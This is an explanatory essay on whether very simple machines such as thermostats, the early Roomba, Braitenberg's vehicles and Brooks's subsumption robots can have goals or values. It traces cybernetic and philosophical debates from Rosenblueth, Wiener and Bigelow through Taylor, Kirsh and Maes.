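# Whether very simple machines can have goals or values

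## Two simple machines and the question they raise

A thermostat switches a heater on and off to keep a room near a chosen temperature. A robot vacuum drives around a room and cleans the floor. People say that the thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, or that the vacuum wants to get under the sofa. Philosophers, roboticists and cyberneticists (who study control and communication in machines and animals) have argued since the 1940s about whether such talk is literally true. Some hold that these machines do have goals. Others think that they only behave as if they did, or that the only goals involved are those of the people who build and buy them.

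Simple machines make good test cases because we understand exactly how they work. An engineer can write down what a basic thermostat does in three lines. If two people read those lines and still disagree about whether the thermostat has a goal, they disagree about what a goal is.

### The first Roomba

Joe Jones and his colleague Paul Sandin proposed a small floor-cleaning robot to their employer, iRobot, in the summer of 1999, and the company launched it as the Roomba in September 2002. Jones (2020), in *Don’t Fear the Robot*, reduces the job to two requirements: the robot must visit every part of the floor, and it must not get stuck. The round body helps with getting stuck, since a disc with its wheels on the diameter can always turn on the spot. The program does the rest, and at its smallest it needs only two "behaviours", routines that run side by side and can each send commands to the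 motors. (Rodney Brooks had split up a robot's control program in this way at MIT in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985).)

Jones calls the two behaviours Cruise and Escape. Cruise takes no sensor input and constantly sends a single command to drive forward. Escape depends on two switches on the front bumper. It sends a command to spin right when the left switch closes and to spin left when the right switch closes. If both close at once, the choice of direction is arbitrary. When both are open, Escape sends nothing.

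Cruise always issues a command, so every collision produces two conflicting commands. Code called the arbiter passes on the one with the higher priority, and Escape ranks above Cruise. DPRG's *Subsumption for the SR04 and jBot Robots* reproduces a simple arbiter from *Mobile Robots*, a textbook that Jones co-wrote. It is a loop that first copies Cruise's command into the variable that drives the motors, then goes through the other behaviours in turn and lets each one that has a command overwrite the variable. Priority here is just the order of the lines, and Escape comes last, so its command overrides the others.

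Such a robot, placed in the middle of a room, drives straight ahead because only Cruise is sending a command. When it hits a chair leg on its left side, the left switch closes, Escape's command replaces Cruise's, and the robot spins right until the way is clear. The switch then opens, Escape stops sending commands, and the robot drives forward in its new direction. Given enough time, the brush covers the whole floor this way. Jones remarks that observers nearly always credit the robot with intentions and plans it does not have.

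The product was more complex than this. *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* (Jones and Mass, 2004), a patent filed three months before the launch, describes a robot that also spirals outwards over open floor, follows walls, backs off from stairs and has a family of escape routines. After a bump it picks a new heading at random, typically between 90 and 270 degrees from the obstacle, using the last digits of a fast-running timer as its random numbers. But the basic structure is the same, with a default behaviour that drives straight, an arbiter, and escape routines that always take priority over the cleaning ones. This structure can also be used for other jobs. Slides from a lecture at MIT (2005) show Jones's diagram of a robot that collects pucks and drops them at a light, with six behaviours, including Cruise and Escape, all feeding one arbiter.

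The Roomba moved at random because sensors that could track its position reliably were too expensive. People advised Jones's team to program the robot to vacuum as a person does, in rows and skipping the parts already done, but software can't record a position that no sensor has measured. One cheap method is to calculate the position by counting the turns of the wheels, but wheels slip, and Jones and Mass point out that the errors add up until the robot misses whole areas. Scanning lasers and ultrasound were better, but Jones puts the cost of a position-sensing system around the year 2000 at more than $1,000 per robot, and the Roomba sold for $199. Jones and Mass estimate that a robot moving at random must run about five times as long as a systematic one with the same brush and speed before one can be confident that it has covered 98% of an empty room.

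The robot also had hardly any memory. *Vacuum Cleaners (Annotated)*, part of a Stanford report on artificial intelligence (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), gives the first Roomba 512 bytes of working memory, enough for roughly eighty words of English. Jones and Mass describe a version with half that, plus 16 kilobytes of permanent memory for the program. They say the working memory stored, among other things, the average distance between bumps, the time and distance run so far, which behaviour was in control, and the current motor commands. Later robot vacuums do build maps of the house, so what is true of the 2002 machine may not be true of them.

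The average distance between bumps is a good specimen of how much the robot carries over from one moment to the next. After each bump the program computes

new average = ¾ × old average + ¼ × latest distance.

If the old average is 2 metres and the robot has just run 4 metres without touching anything, the new average is 2.5 metres. A high average suggests open floor, and the program goes back to spiralling. A low average suggests a tight spot, and an escape routine takes over. That one number is all the robot retains of dozens of collisions. A robot like this, whose next action depends on its current sensor readings and little or no memory, is called a *reactive robot*. Jones told Reese (2015), in *Joe Jones*, that "really small, reactive robots" had excited him in 1988.

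### The thermostat

Take a thermostat that someone has set to 20°C, with a switching band of half a degree either side. Its complete rule is:

- below 19.5°C, switch the heater on;
- above 20.5°C, switch the heater off;
- in between, leave the heater as it is.

On a cold morning the room is at 17°C and the heater comes on. It stays on as the temperature rises past 19.5°C and goes off at 20.5°C. The room then loses heat through the walls and roof, and when the temperature falls to 19.5°C the heater comes on again. This cycle repeats for as long as the weather is cold.

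The band is there because a thermometer reading jitters. With a single switching temperature, the jitter would turn the heater on and off needlessly whenever the room was close to 20°C, as the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* explains. The gap between the two switching temperatures (here one degree) is called hysteresis. The actual temperature strays outside the band because a heater that has just gone off is still hot. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) adds that a good thermostat therefore anticipates a little and turns the heater off early. Because of the third line of the rule, the reading alone does not determine whether the heater is on at exactly 20°C; that depends on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. So even this machine has one bit of memory, stored in the position of the switch.

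Control engineers call the 20°C the *set point*, the value towards which the system corrects. The arrangement is *negative feedback*: a departure from some value causes action that reduces the departure. The *controlled variable* is the quantity that the system keeps steady against disturbances by its own action. Here it is the temperature at the sensor, which may differ from the temperature elsewhere in the house. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a thermostat in a living room with a roaring fire. The thermostat works perfectly, but it responds to the temperature of the living room, so someone in the study is left uncomfortably cold.

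The Roomba also uses negative feedback when it follows a wall. In the robot Jones and Mass describe, a sensor on the right side sends out infrared light and detects whether any reflects back. If the reflection disappears, the program steers slightly towards the wall, and if it reappears, the program steers away. The robot therefore weaves along the wall at the edge of the sensor's range, about two centimetres. It does the same along a cupboard, because it cannot distinguish a wall from any other solid obstacle.

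### What the machines are for

Both machines accomplish a *task*, which here means an outcome that a machine's behaviour normally brings about and that someone wants, such as a clean floor or a warm room. Saying that a machine accomplishes a task implies nothing about what is inside it. Jones and Mass compare the spread of the robot's coverage to a gas released into one chamber of a container, which is dense near the starting point at first and eventually even everywhere. The gas fills the container quite reliably, and that would also count as a task if somebody, such as a fumigator, wanted it filled.

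The *designer's purpose* is what the maker built the machine to do, whether or not anything in the machine corresponds to it. It usually coincides with the task, but the two differed in one episode of Jones's story. About two weeks before the design had to freeze for manufacture, the team ran the latest prototype over some test dirt, and it failed to pick the dirt up. The brush was flinging dirt about in a cloud, and a longer cover behind it solved the problem. Before the fix, the prototype's purpose was still to clean floors, even though it didn't clean them. The two also differ when an owner runs the robot to entertain a cat, a task that no designer had in mind.

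### Four questions in one, and a fifth

People generally agree that a machine can have a task or a designer's purpose, but they disagree about whether it can have a goal, partly because "does it have a goal?" combines four separate questions.

One question is whether the machine corrects towards an outcome. If someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat's heater runs for longer, which brings the temperature back. If someone drops crumbs behind a Roomba that has only Cruise and Escape, neither switch closes, so the robot carries on as before. It may well pick up the crumbs later, but their presence won't have caused it to return. One could reply that the loop should include the owner, who sees the crumbs and starts the robot again the next day. A theory of goals has to specify how much of the surroundings to count as part of the loop.

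A second question is whether the machine represents an outcome. A *represented goal* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and guides action towards it. This is easy to confuse with correction, because thermostats seem to do both, but either can occur without the other. The Pearson chapter has a worked example, a car's cruise control, that happens to show this. On the car in question each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill gradient takes off 5 mph, so with throttle *u* and gradient *w* the speed is

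*y* = 10*u* − 5*w*.

Suppose that the controller simply takes the speed the driver has asked for, *r*, and sets the throttle to *r*/10, without consulting the speedometer. Then *y* = *r* − 5*w*. Asked for 65 mph, the car does 65 on the flat and 60 up a 1% hill, and stays at 60. Something in this controller plausibly stands for 65 mph and guides what it does, yet nothing corrects the shortfall. Now let the controller compare the two speeds and set *u* = 10(*r* − *y*). A little algebra gives

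*y* = (100*r* − 5*w*)/101,

and the same hill costs about 0.05 mph instead of 5. (The car also settles slightly below 65 on the flat, which engineers fix by asking for slightly more.) That is what negative feedback buys.

The Roomba's wall-following is the opposite case. The robot corrects towards a certain distance from the wall, but the direction in which its infrared emitter and detector point sets that distance, and the routine has no stored number to compare with a measurement. It is harder to say whether a thermostat's setting counts as a representation. Users turned older models to the desired temperature by hand, while newer ones store temperatures for the whole week, and it isn't obvious that the difference matters. The Roomba's stopping rules are better evidence of whether it represents a clean floor as a goal. Jones and Mass have the robot shut off once it has run for a minimum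 time and a minimum distance, or when it reaches a maximum time, regardless of the state of the floor.

Another question is whether it helps *us* to describe the machine as having a goal. An *intentional description* explains or predicts a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Jones firmly denies that his robots have a human sort of inner life, yet he writes that Escape "watches" the bumper and that he and Sandin expected their robot, like a puppy, to "try very hard to please". This is consistent, because a way of talking can be convenient whatever is going on inside the machine. How much it helps may depend on who is using it. Someone who has the program in front of them needs the shorthand less than someone who is only watching the robot.

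The remaining question is whether the goal, if there is one, is the machine's own. A resident chose 20°C. If she turns the setting down to 15°C, the thermostat will hold the room at 15°C just as steadily. One natural view is that the goal was always hers and the thermostat was only a means to it. Another possible view is that a goal can start with one party and come to belong to another, but anyone who holds it has to explain what the transfer would take.

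A person can consistently answer yes to some of these questions and no to others, and two people who seem to disagree about thermostats may be answering different questions.

Whether a machine can have values is a further question. A *value* is a standard by which a system ranks outcomes or goals and which matters to it, and people dispute what "matters" requires. The Roomba's arbiter ranks commands to the motors, with Escape always beating Cruise. Whether that could ever amount to ranking outcomes, and whether any outcome could matter to such a machine, are separate problems. The second involves the idea of an *interest*, a stake in how things go, such that events can be good or bad for the one who has it. When the robot in the patent has wedged itself under a couch, it performs what Jones and Mass call "panic" turns. If those fail, it shuts down and signals for help, which saves the battery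 and spares the furniture. The owner plainly has an interest in all that, but the word "panic" doesn't settle whether being stuck is also bad for the robot.

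## Performing a task without a stored goal

The Roomba cleans floors even though its program contains no description of a clean floor. Roboticists had been building machines on this principle since the mid-1980s, and some of them concluded that if nothing inside a machine represents the job it does, its purpose exists only in an observer's description. Whether that follows depends on how such machines work, and the simplest of them needs only two wires.

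### Two sensors and two wheels

Valentino Braitenberg, a brain scientist and cybernetician, described a series of imaginary toy vehicles in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One of the earliest has a light sensor at each front corner and a motor on each of its two wheels. A wire runs from each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, and brighter light makes that wheel turn faster:

left wheel speed = *k* × right sensor reading

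right wheel speed = *k* × left sensor reading

Suppose there is a lamp ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one 0.6, and let *k* be 0.5 metres per second. The left wheel then runs at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 m/s and the right wheel at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 m/s. The right wheel covers more ground, so the vehicle curves to the left, towards the lamp. Its turning rate is the difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels. If the wheels are 0.2 metres apart, that is

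(0.40 − 0.30) / 0.2 = 0.5 radians per second,

or about 29 degrees per second. Meanwhile the middle of the vehicle moves forward at the average of the two speeds, 0.35 m/s.

As the vehicle turns, the lamp ends up in front of it, the two readings become equal and the turning stops. If it overshoots, the right sensor receives more light and the vehicle turns back. If someone carries the lamp across the room, the vehicle follows. Both readings rise as it gets closer, so it speeds up and hits the lamp at close to its top speed.

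If the wires are uncrossed, so that each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the same readings run the left wheel at 0.40 m/s and the right wheel at 0.30 m/s, and the vehicle turns away from the lamp at 0.5 radians per second. It slows down as the light fades. Braitenberg calls this version a coward and the crossed one aggressive, and he later says that a vehicle with more sensors has values. He is being playful, but he also makes the serious point that it is much easier to invent a machine like this than to work out its wiring by watching it.

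The crossed vehicle has no memory, and no part of it records where the lamp is or whether it has arrived, so if the lamp is behind a glass door, the vehicle pushes against the glass until the battery runs out. If the lamp is exactly behind the vehicle and both sensors pick up the same faint glow, it drives slowly away until a bump in the floor makes the readings unequal and it turns back toward the lamp. *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Maes's survey of such robots and programs, cites Braitenberg for the idea that a machine's behaviour has to be understood together with its surroundings. It also cites Herbert Simon, who observed that the complicated path of an ant across a beach reflects the beach more than the ant.

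### Allen, layer by layer

Earlier robots with goals worked very differently. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built the best-known one, Shakey, around 1970. As Brooks explains in *New Approaches to Robotics*, someone typed a goal on a teletype, and a computer turned the images from Shakey's camera into statements of formal logic. A planning program then worked out a sequence of actions, such as pushing a block out of the way. Shakey's goal is easy to identify because it was a string of symbols in the computer. The method had drawbacks, however. Shakey's rooms were bare apart from some large painted blocks and wedges, and Brooks (1991) complains in *Intelligence Without Reason* that robots of this type were painfully slow even with the most powerful computers available.

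Brooks's group at MIT started a mobile robot project in January 1985, and its first robot was Allen. In *MIT Mobile Robots*, Flynn and Brooks (1987) describe Allen as having a ring of twelve sonar sensors and a cable to an outside computer that ran its control program. The team built the program in three layers, adding each on top of the last.

The bottom layer, *avoid*, treats each sonar echo as a push away from whatever reflected it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. An object half a metre to the left pushes Allen to the right with a strength of 1/0.5² = 4, and an object one metre to the right pushes it to the left with a strength of 1, so the net push is 3 to the right. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room and moved away when someone walked up to it.

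The next layer, *wander*, produces a random heading about every ten seconds. The program adds this heading to the push from the obstacles, so the robot moves around and still moves out of people's way.

The top layer, *explore*, picks a distant place and tries to steer the robot there. Suppose the place is 5 metres straight ahead and, after 2 metres, the avoid layer pushes the robot 1 metre to the left to get round a person. The explore layer tracks the robot's movement from the turning of its wheels, so it calculates that the destination is now 3 metres further forward and 1 metre to the right. It then sends down a new heading, about 18 degrees to the right of the original line. The wander layer makes no such correction when an obstacle diverts the robot from its random heading.

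Brooks called this design the *subsumption architecture*. Each layer is a network of finite-state machines, small devices that can be in only a few states and have fixed rules for moving between them. The machines send one another messages over fixed wires. Each message is a number, typically 8 bits long, and Brooks notes that its meaning depends on the design of the machines at both ends of the wire. The machines have no shared memory in which to look up one another's results.

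A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways, which Müller (2007) describes in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* It can suppress an input, replacing the message arriving at a lower machine with its own, or inhibit an output, stopping a lower machine's message from getting out. When Allen's explore layer has a destination, it suppresses the wander layer's random heading and substitutes its own. The avoid layer keeps working regardless, even if every layer above it breaks down.

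Allen can combine a heading and a push into a compromise, whereas in the smallest Roomba program one behaviour's command overwrites the other's. This still takes very little computing. Flynn and Brooks report that the team put three similar layers (avoid, wander and follow) on a single logic chip in each of two toy cars, which they named Tom and Jerry.

### Herbert and the soda cans

Allen only moved around. Its successor, Herbert, was supposed to find empty soda cans in an office, pick them up and bring them back, which looks much more purposeful. Flynn and Brooks call this "the goal in life chosen for Herbert". When they wrote that, in November 1987, Herbert could avoid obstacles and follow walls but did not yet have a working arm.

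Jonathan Connell describes the finished robot in his doctoral thesis, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989). It had more than forty behaviours spread over 24 small processors, a laser rangefinder for spotting cans, an arm for picking them up, and a compass to help it get home. No part of the system contained the whole procedure. Brooks explains in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) how the steps followed one another:

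- The can-finding behaviours drive the robot until it is lined up with a can. They send no message to the arm.
- The arm's behaviours monitor the wheels. When the wheels stop turning, the arm starts to reach.
- An infrared beam crosses the gap between the two fingers. When anything breaks the beam, the hand closes.
- When the hand has closed on something, the arm pulls back, and the robot can set off for home.

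Each step changes the robot's body or its surroundings, and the next behaviour responds to the change. A planning robot would need to record in memory that it now has a can, but in Herbert the closed hand itself triggers the next behaviour. If a person puts a can between the fingers, the hand closes and the arm pulls back just as they would if the robot had found the can itself, though a hand built like this will also close on a thumb.

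Connell presents Herbert as a working robot, and its separate skills did work. But the robot as a whole was very unreliable, and there seems to be no record of it retrieving a can from start to finish without a fault. By the late 1990s, no other robot built purely in layers had performed as well.

### The argument about observers

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks concluded from these robots that it is "only the observer of the Creature who imputes a central representation". "Creature" is his word for a complete robot of this kind, which he describes as a collection of competing behaviours with "no central purposeful locus of control". The blog post *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013) reproduces the passage.

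Turned into an argument about goals, this becomes:

1. The robot performs its task.
2. No internal token (no state, message or stored number) stands for the outcome of the task.
3. If nothing inside the robot stands for the outcome, the purpose belongs only to the observer's description.
4. So the purpose is something that the observer imputes.

This reconstruction goes further than the quotation, which rules out only a *central* representation or a *central* seat of purpose. A robot might lack both and still have goals distributed among its parts. The stronger version is still worth examining because it is the one that bears on thermostats and Roombas.

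The claim that the robot performs its task is true of some of these machines. Braitenberg's vehicle would reach any lamp with a clear path to it, apart from the odd case of the lamp directly behind. The Roomba gets the floor clean eventually. Herbert is the weak case, and unfortunately it is also the most interesting one, because collecting cans takes a sequence of different actions in the right order. If Herbert had done this reliably, it would have been strong evidence that a robot can get through a long, structured job without storing the goal anywhere. What it actually did is weaker evidence, because one possible explanation of its failures is that it lacked a stored goal to return to when a step went wrong. (Bad sensors are another.)

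### Does nothing stand for the outcome?

The claim that no internal token stands for the outcome is plausible for the two-wire vehicle. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991), a reply to Brooks's paper, raises a general worry about it. Brooks's robots have many wires whose signals go up and down with things in the world, such as edges and obstacles. If that is enough for a signal to represent something, Kirsh points out, the robots contain many representations. Brooks more or less agrees in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, where he calls the sonar pushes in Allen's bottom layer an internal representation.

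This doesn't yet give the robot a represented goal. The signal in the left wire of Braitenberg's vehicle varies with the light currently falling on the left sensor. The same light produces the same signal whether or not the vehicle is heading toward the lamp, and would do so even if the wires were uncrossed and the vehicle drove away. The signal carries information about current conditions, but a represented goal has to stand for an outcome, which often hasn't happened yet.

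Brooks draws much the same distinction in answering critics who took him to say that robots should contain no representations at all. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, as quoted by Jordanous (2020) in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he rejects traditional schemes of representation and explicit representations of goals inside the machine, but accepts "representations which are partial models of the world". A robot may therefore represent a wall without explicitly representing what it is trying to achieve.

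Allen's top layer makes that line hard to maintain. The explore layer picks a place, keeps track of its distance and direction, and steers the robot until the distance is zero. In the example above, "3 metres forward and 1 metre right" is a partial model of the world, since it describes where a place is relative to the robot. It also directs the robot to that place. Before the robot arrives, those numbers represent an outcome that hasn't happened, and if they were different the robot would go somewhere else. That is very close to the definition of a represented goal. Brooks himself uses the word "goal" in *New Approaches to Robotics*, where he describes Allen as almost entirely reactive, with a non-reactive layer that "would select a goal to head toward".

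His defence is that the explore layer's machinery is nothing special. It consists of the same finite-state machines as the other layers, passing the same sort of numbers, and the wiring diagram shows no obvious boundary between the layer that has a destination and the layers that don't. This is a good reason to deny that Allen has a *symbolic* goal, the sort that Shakey had, but not to deny that it has any goal at all. A bank balance and a telephone number can be stored in the same kind of memory, and one of them is a bank balance because of how the bank's software uses it.

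The argument therefore has to be made separately for each robot, and sometimes for each layer. Braitenberg's vehicle has no representation of reaching the lamp. Allen's wander layer doesn't represent a destination, because it has none. The explore layer does seem to represent where the robot is going, but only for the current trip. It doesn't also represent having explored the building, which is the job it does over an afternoon. Herbert, as Brooks describes it, is another mixed case. Individual behaviours may well have their own small targets, such as lining up the hand with the can, but nothing represents the can's arrival at the depot while the robot is still looking for cans.

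### What the observer contributes

Even if a robot has no token for the outcome, it doesn't follow that the purpose belongs only to the observer's description. An observer who says "it is heading for the lamp" is right about Braitenberg's crossed vehicle and wrong about the uncrossed one. The two vehicles have the same parts, and the observer can be equally imaginative about both, so the difference lies in the wiring. Whether the observer's description fits therefore depends largely on the machine.

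Brooks writes in *Intelligence without Representation* that a Creature's purpose is implicit in its higher-level purposes or layers, and that no process needs to select among explicitly represented goals. An implicit purpose is still a purpose of some sort, and it is in the robot, so someone who holds this view can't also say that purpose is entirely the observer's contribution. The most coherent reading is probably that the observer is wrong only in assuming that orderly behaviour must be produced by a central controller that represents the goal.

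A robot called Flakey further weakens the inference that if a machine stores no token of a goal, the goal exists only in the observer's mind. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling built its control system in the 1980s at SRI (formerly the Stanford Research Institute). According to Brooks, the programmer wrote down goals that the robot should try to satisfy, together with a formal account of how its sensors and motors related to the world. Before the robot ever moved, software translated these into a network of logic gates and delay elements. The running robot manipulated no symbols for its goals, because the translation had removed them. Yet the method came with a proof that the gates would do what the specification asked for, provided that the account of the sensors and motors was accurate. An observer who says that Flakey's goal is to reach a certain doorway can therefore check this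 against the specification and the proof.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling concluded that an observer can legitimately talk about a robot's beliefs and goals even if the robot handles no symbols while it runs, and Brooks lists this among the insights behind the movement. This conclusion fits badly with the idea that observers merely project purposes onto machines. A sceptic can answer that the programmers wrote the specification, so the goal was theirs. That may be right, but it places the purpose with the designer rather than the observer, who could be mistaken about it without knowing the designer's plans. The same applies to Herbert, whose goal someone else chose.

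### Maes: goals without a planner

Pattie Maes, who worked in the same laboratory, accepted much of the criticism of planning robots but thought that people had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. She replied in *Situated Agents Can Have Goals* (1990). A *situated* agent is one that senses and acts directly in its surroundings. In robots like Allen, the designer decides beforehand which behaviour takes priority in which circumstances. This makes the robots quick, but nobody can give them a different goal without rewiring them. Maes wanted to keep the small independent modules and add goals that could change while the robot was running.

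In her design, each module has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, a list of its expected effects, and a number called its activation. The current situation adds activation to modules whose conditions are met, and the goals add activation to modules whose effects would satisfy them. A module that cannot run yet passes activation back to modules that would make its missing conditions true. A runnable module runs when its activation is high enough and higher than that of any other runnable module.

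A robot vacuum could have a full battery as its goal, with one module for charging and another for driving to the dock. The goal activates the charging module, which can't run because the robot isn't at the dock. The charging module then passes activation to the driving module, which can run. The robot drives to the dock and then charges, although no part of the program produces a plan that specifies this order.

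The modules can also inhibit one another. In one of Maes's test problems, a simulated robot had to sand a board and spray-paint itself, and painting itself put it out of action. The sanding modules can run only while the robot is working, so they reduce the activation of the painting module. The robot therefore tends to finish sanding the board before it paints itself.

Maes's design is good evidence that a robot can have goals without a central planner, but it does not refute what Brooks says about his own robots. Maes gives her machine explicit entries for the outcomes to be achieved, which Brooks left out of his. Someone also has to list the expected effects of every module, and if those lists are wrong, activation goes to the wrong modules. Her design does not show that the Roomba or the two-wire vehicle has a goal.

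In her later survey, Maes takes a broader view of goals. She defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment, and she allows several kinds of goals: states to reach, rewards to maximise, or internal needs to keep within bounds. She also accepts goals that are "emergent observable properties", which an observer can see in the behaviour but can't trace to any one structure. One of her examples of emergence is Maja Matarić's wall-following robot. It corrects its distance from the wall much as the Roomba does, but it uses one module to steer inwards and another to steer outwards, and neither can follow a wall by itself.

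An autonomous vacuuming robot is one of her examples of an agent, so on this usage it has goals by definition. This is convenient for engineers, who need a way to talk about what a robot is meant to do. But it settles very little about whether simple machines have goals, because anyone who doubts that a reactive vacuum has goals can also doubt that it is an agent.

### Kirsh: how far a robot can get without them

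Kirsh asks how much a robot can do without concepts, meaning the ability to pick out a property that different things share and to reason about it when those things are out of sight. (He reports Brooks's suggestion that 97% of human activity doesn't need concepts.) He begins by granting that such a robot can do a lot. His example is an artificial insect that feeds on sugar and has slow but cunning predators. It has modules for feeding, moving, running away and stopping short, and each one switches on in response to something the insect can sense nearby. The insect will run, wander or feed at different times *as if* it were choosing between many goals, but the builder has fixed the order of preference in the wiring.

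According to Kirsh, a machine can perform a task without a stored goal as long as its surroundings contain enough perceptible clues to what to do next and a wrong move does no lasting harm. In a jigsaw, his example, one can see immediately whether a piece fits, and placing one piece correctly never interferes with placing the next. Making tea for guests, by contrast, requires knowing how many people are coming and whether there are enough cups, and arranging the tray to allow for the items still to be added and the walk to the parlour. The pouring and stirring may be reflexes, but the clues for the rest aren't all in view. Kirsh expects the same difficulty wherever a robot has to predict other agents, prepare for events it can't sense yet, take advice or solve problems.

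In discussing desire, he says that robots like Brooks's have an "impoverished goal system". He compares them to a person who opens the refrigerator with no fixed idea of what to take and chooses from what is there. Hunger outranks thirst, and thirst outranks the look of the food, but thirst takes over when hunger is low. Each want builds up over time and drops when the creature satisfies it, much as a capacitor stores and releases electrical charge. The creature can act on these wants without picturing a future meal.

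The same person might instead have to choose between a nasty breakfast and a voucher for a five-course lunch at a good restaurant. Kirsh would take the voucher. Hunger is his main concern in both cases, but taste, comfort, diet and the prospect of lunch also matter, and no fixed ranking of a few wants will give sensible answers across many such choices. Making them well requires weighing the options, including ones that are out of sight.

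A defender of the layered approach could reply that the designer can always add another behaviour for the difficult case. Herbert came to have more than forty behaviours this way. Kirsh, discussing how robots recover from failures, answers that the cases become too numerous to manage, and that any order among them comes from a designer who used concepts to work out the answers and then compiled them into the machine. If he is right, even a very capable reactive robot is no evidence that goals are dispensable, because its designer had to think about goals to build it.

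But this argument is about what a robot can do. The two-wire vehicle, the thermostat and the first Roomba don't have to plan, and their makers found that a few fixed responses were enough. Kirsh even says such robots have a goal system, though a poor one, but he doesn't explain why it counts as a system of *goals* when so little in it represents anything the robot is supposed to achieve.

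## Goals as states that a system corrects towards

In the 1940s, cyberneticists proposed that a system has a goal if its departures from some state cause it to act in ways that reduce them. The system doesn't have to store anything to meet this definition. If they were right, the thermostat and Braitenberg's crossed vehicle each have a goal. The Roomba would have goals too, though a clean floor may not be one of them.

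### The torpedo and the clock

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed studying animals and machines purely from the outside, by their inputs and outputs. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there.

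In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they think human purposes are real. A person who lifts a glass of water to her mouth, for example, chooses the outcome, not which muscles contract or in what order.

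In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reject the idea that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is an obvious exception. A clock is designed for a purpose and moves in an orderly way, but its hands are not heading towards any final condition. Someone may use a gun for a purpose, but it can just as well be fired at random. By contrast, purpose is intrinsic to the way a torpedo that homes in on a ship works, because it steers by correcting for how far off course it is.

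The paper reserves the word "teleological" (directed to an end) for behaviour controlled through negative feedback by the error, which is the difference between the object's present state and the final one. Scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to need a future event, such as the torpedo's explosion, to cause a present one, such as the turn of its rudder. With negative feedback, the torpedo's present error turns the rudder, so nothing has to act backwards in time.

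The paper is less clear about behaviour with no feedback during the action. A snake may strike at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement, and Rosenblueth and colleagues count this as purposeful but not teleological. Yet they write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two claims are consistent only if seeing the frog before the strike counts as feedback. If feedback must come during the action, neither the snake's strike nor the cruise control that takes no reading from the speedometer has a goal.

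The paper does not require a system to predict anything to count as teleological. It treats a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be, and an amoeba, which merely follows whatever attracts it, as both teleological. A machine as simple as Braitenberg's crossed vehicle therefore qualifies. It is nearly the same as the paper's own example of a machine that steers towards a moving light.

### Taylor's objections

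The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* contained an attack on this view, a reply and a rejoinder. In the attack, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) begins with the definitions. He argues that if behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, a rock that sits still while things move around it is behaving. He also notes that the paper he is criticising never defines the "correlation" between an object and its goal, and that in ordinary usage any two related things are correlated.

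Better definitions might deal with those complaints, but his example of a towed torpedo is harder to dismiss. Suppose a ship pulls a torpedo along by a rope tied to its nose. When the ship turns, the rope drags the torpedo round after it, and if a wave knocks the torpedo sideways, the rope pulls it straight again. If the torpedo eventually hits the ship, it has reached a final condition and corrected its course on the way, yet nobody would say that hitting the ship was its purpose.

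The 1943 paper offers an answer, since it counts behaviour as active only when the object itself supplies the energy, and here the ship supplies it. But this answer relies heavily on the source of the energy, when feedback was supposed to be what mattered.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, quotes their example of a car following a man down a road in order to run him over. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether the driver is a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls.

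The man should jump whether the driver is a human or a mechanism. But Taylor, in his rejoinder, explained purposive behaviour by a desire for something and a perhaps unconscious belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The human driver has both, and feedback alone doesn't show that the mechanism has either. Taylor was trying to explain the behaviour that Rosenblueth and Wiener were trying to classify.

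Taylor also pointed out that the idea wasn't new. Perry had examined a very similar idea in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* in 1917 and, as Taylor noted, had used the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with what the agent expects, which is closer to Taylor's view than to Wiener's.

Taylor's most lasting objection concerned how to tell which of a machine's results is its goal. A homing torpedo reliably hits ships, but it also reliably burns fuel and makes noise. Taylor doubted that anyone could pick out one of these as the machine's goal without tacitly relying on what people want from it.

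### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers tried to identify a system's goal from its pattern of behaviour. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) gives the two marks that most of them settled on. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for a certain range of disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome.

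Ernest Nagel developed these marks in detail, and George Sommerhoff worked along similar lines in *Analytical Biology* (1950). Sommerhoff's main concern was that a single success proves little, because the system's response must also suit other circumstances that might have arisen. A heater on a timer that comes on at six on a cold morning would also have come on at six on a warm one, whereas a thermostat would have turned the heater on only if the room was cold.

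Neither mark depends on what anyone intended. Tugby reports Rosenblueth and Wiener's observation that a weapon could turn out to be organised so that it kills innocent people, against its designer's wishes. A system that came about by accident could also have a goal on this account. Intentions are left out deliberately, because the theory is meant to explain purpose in terms that don't already include purposes.

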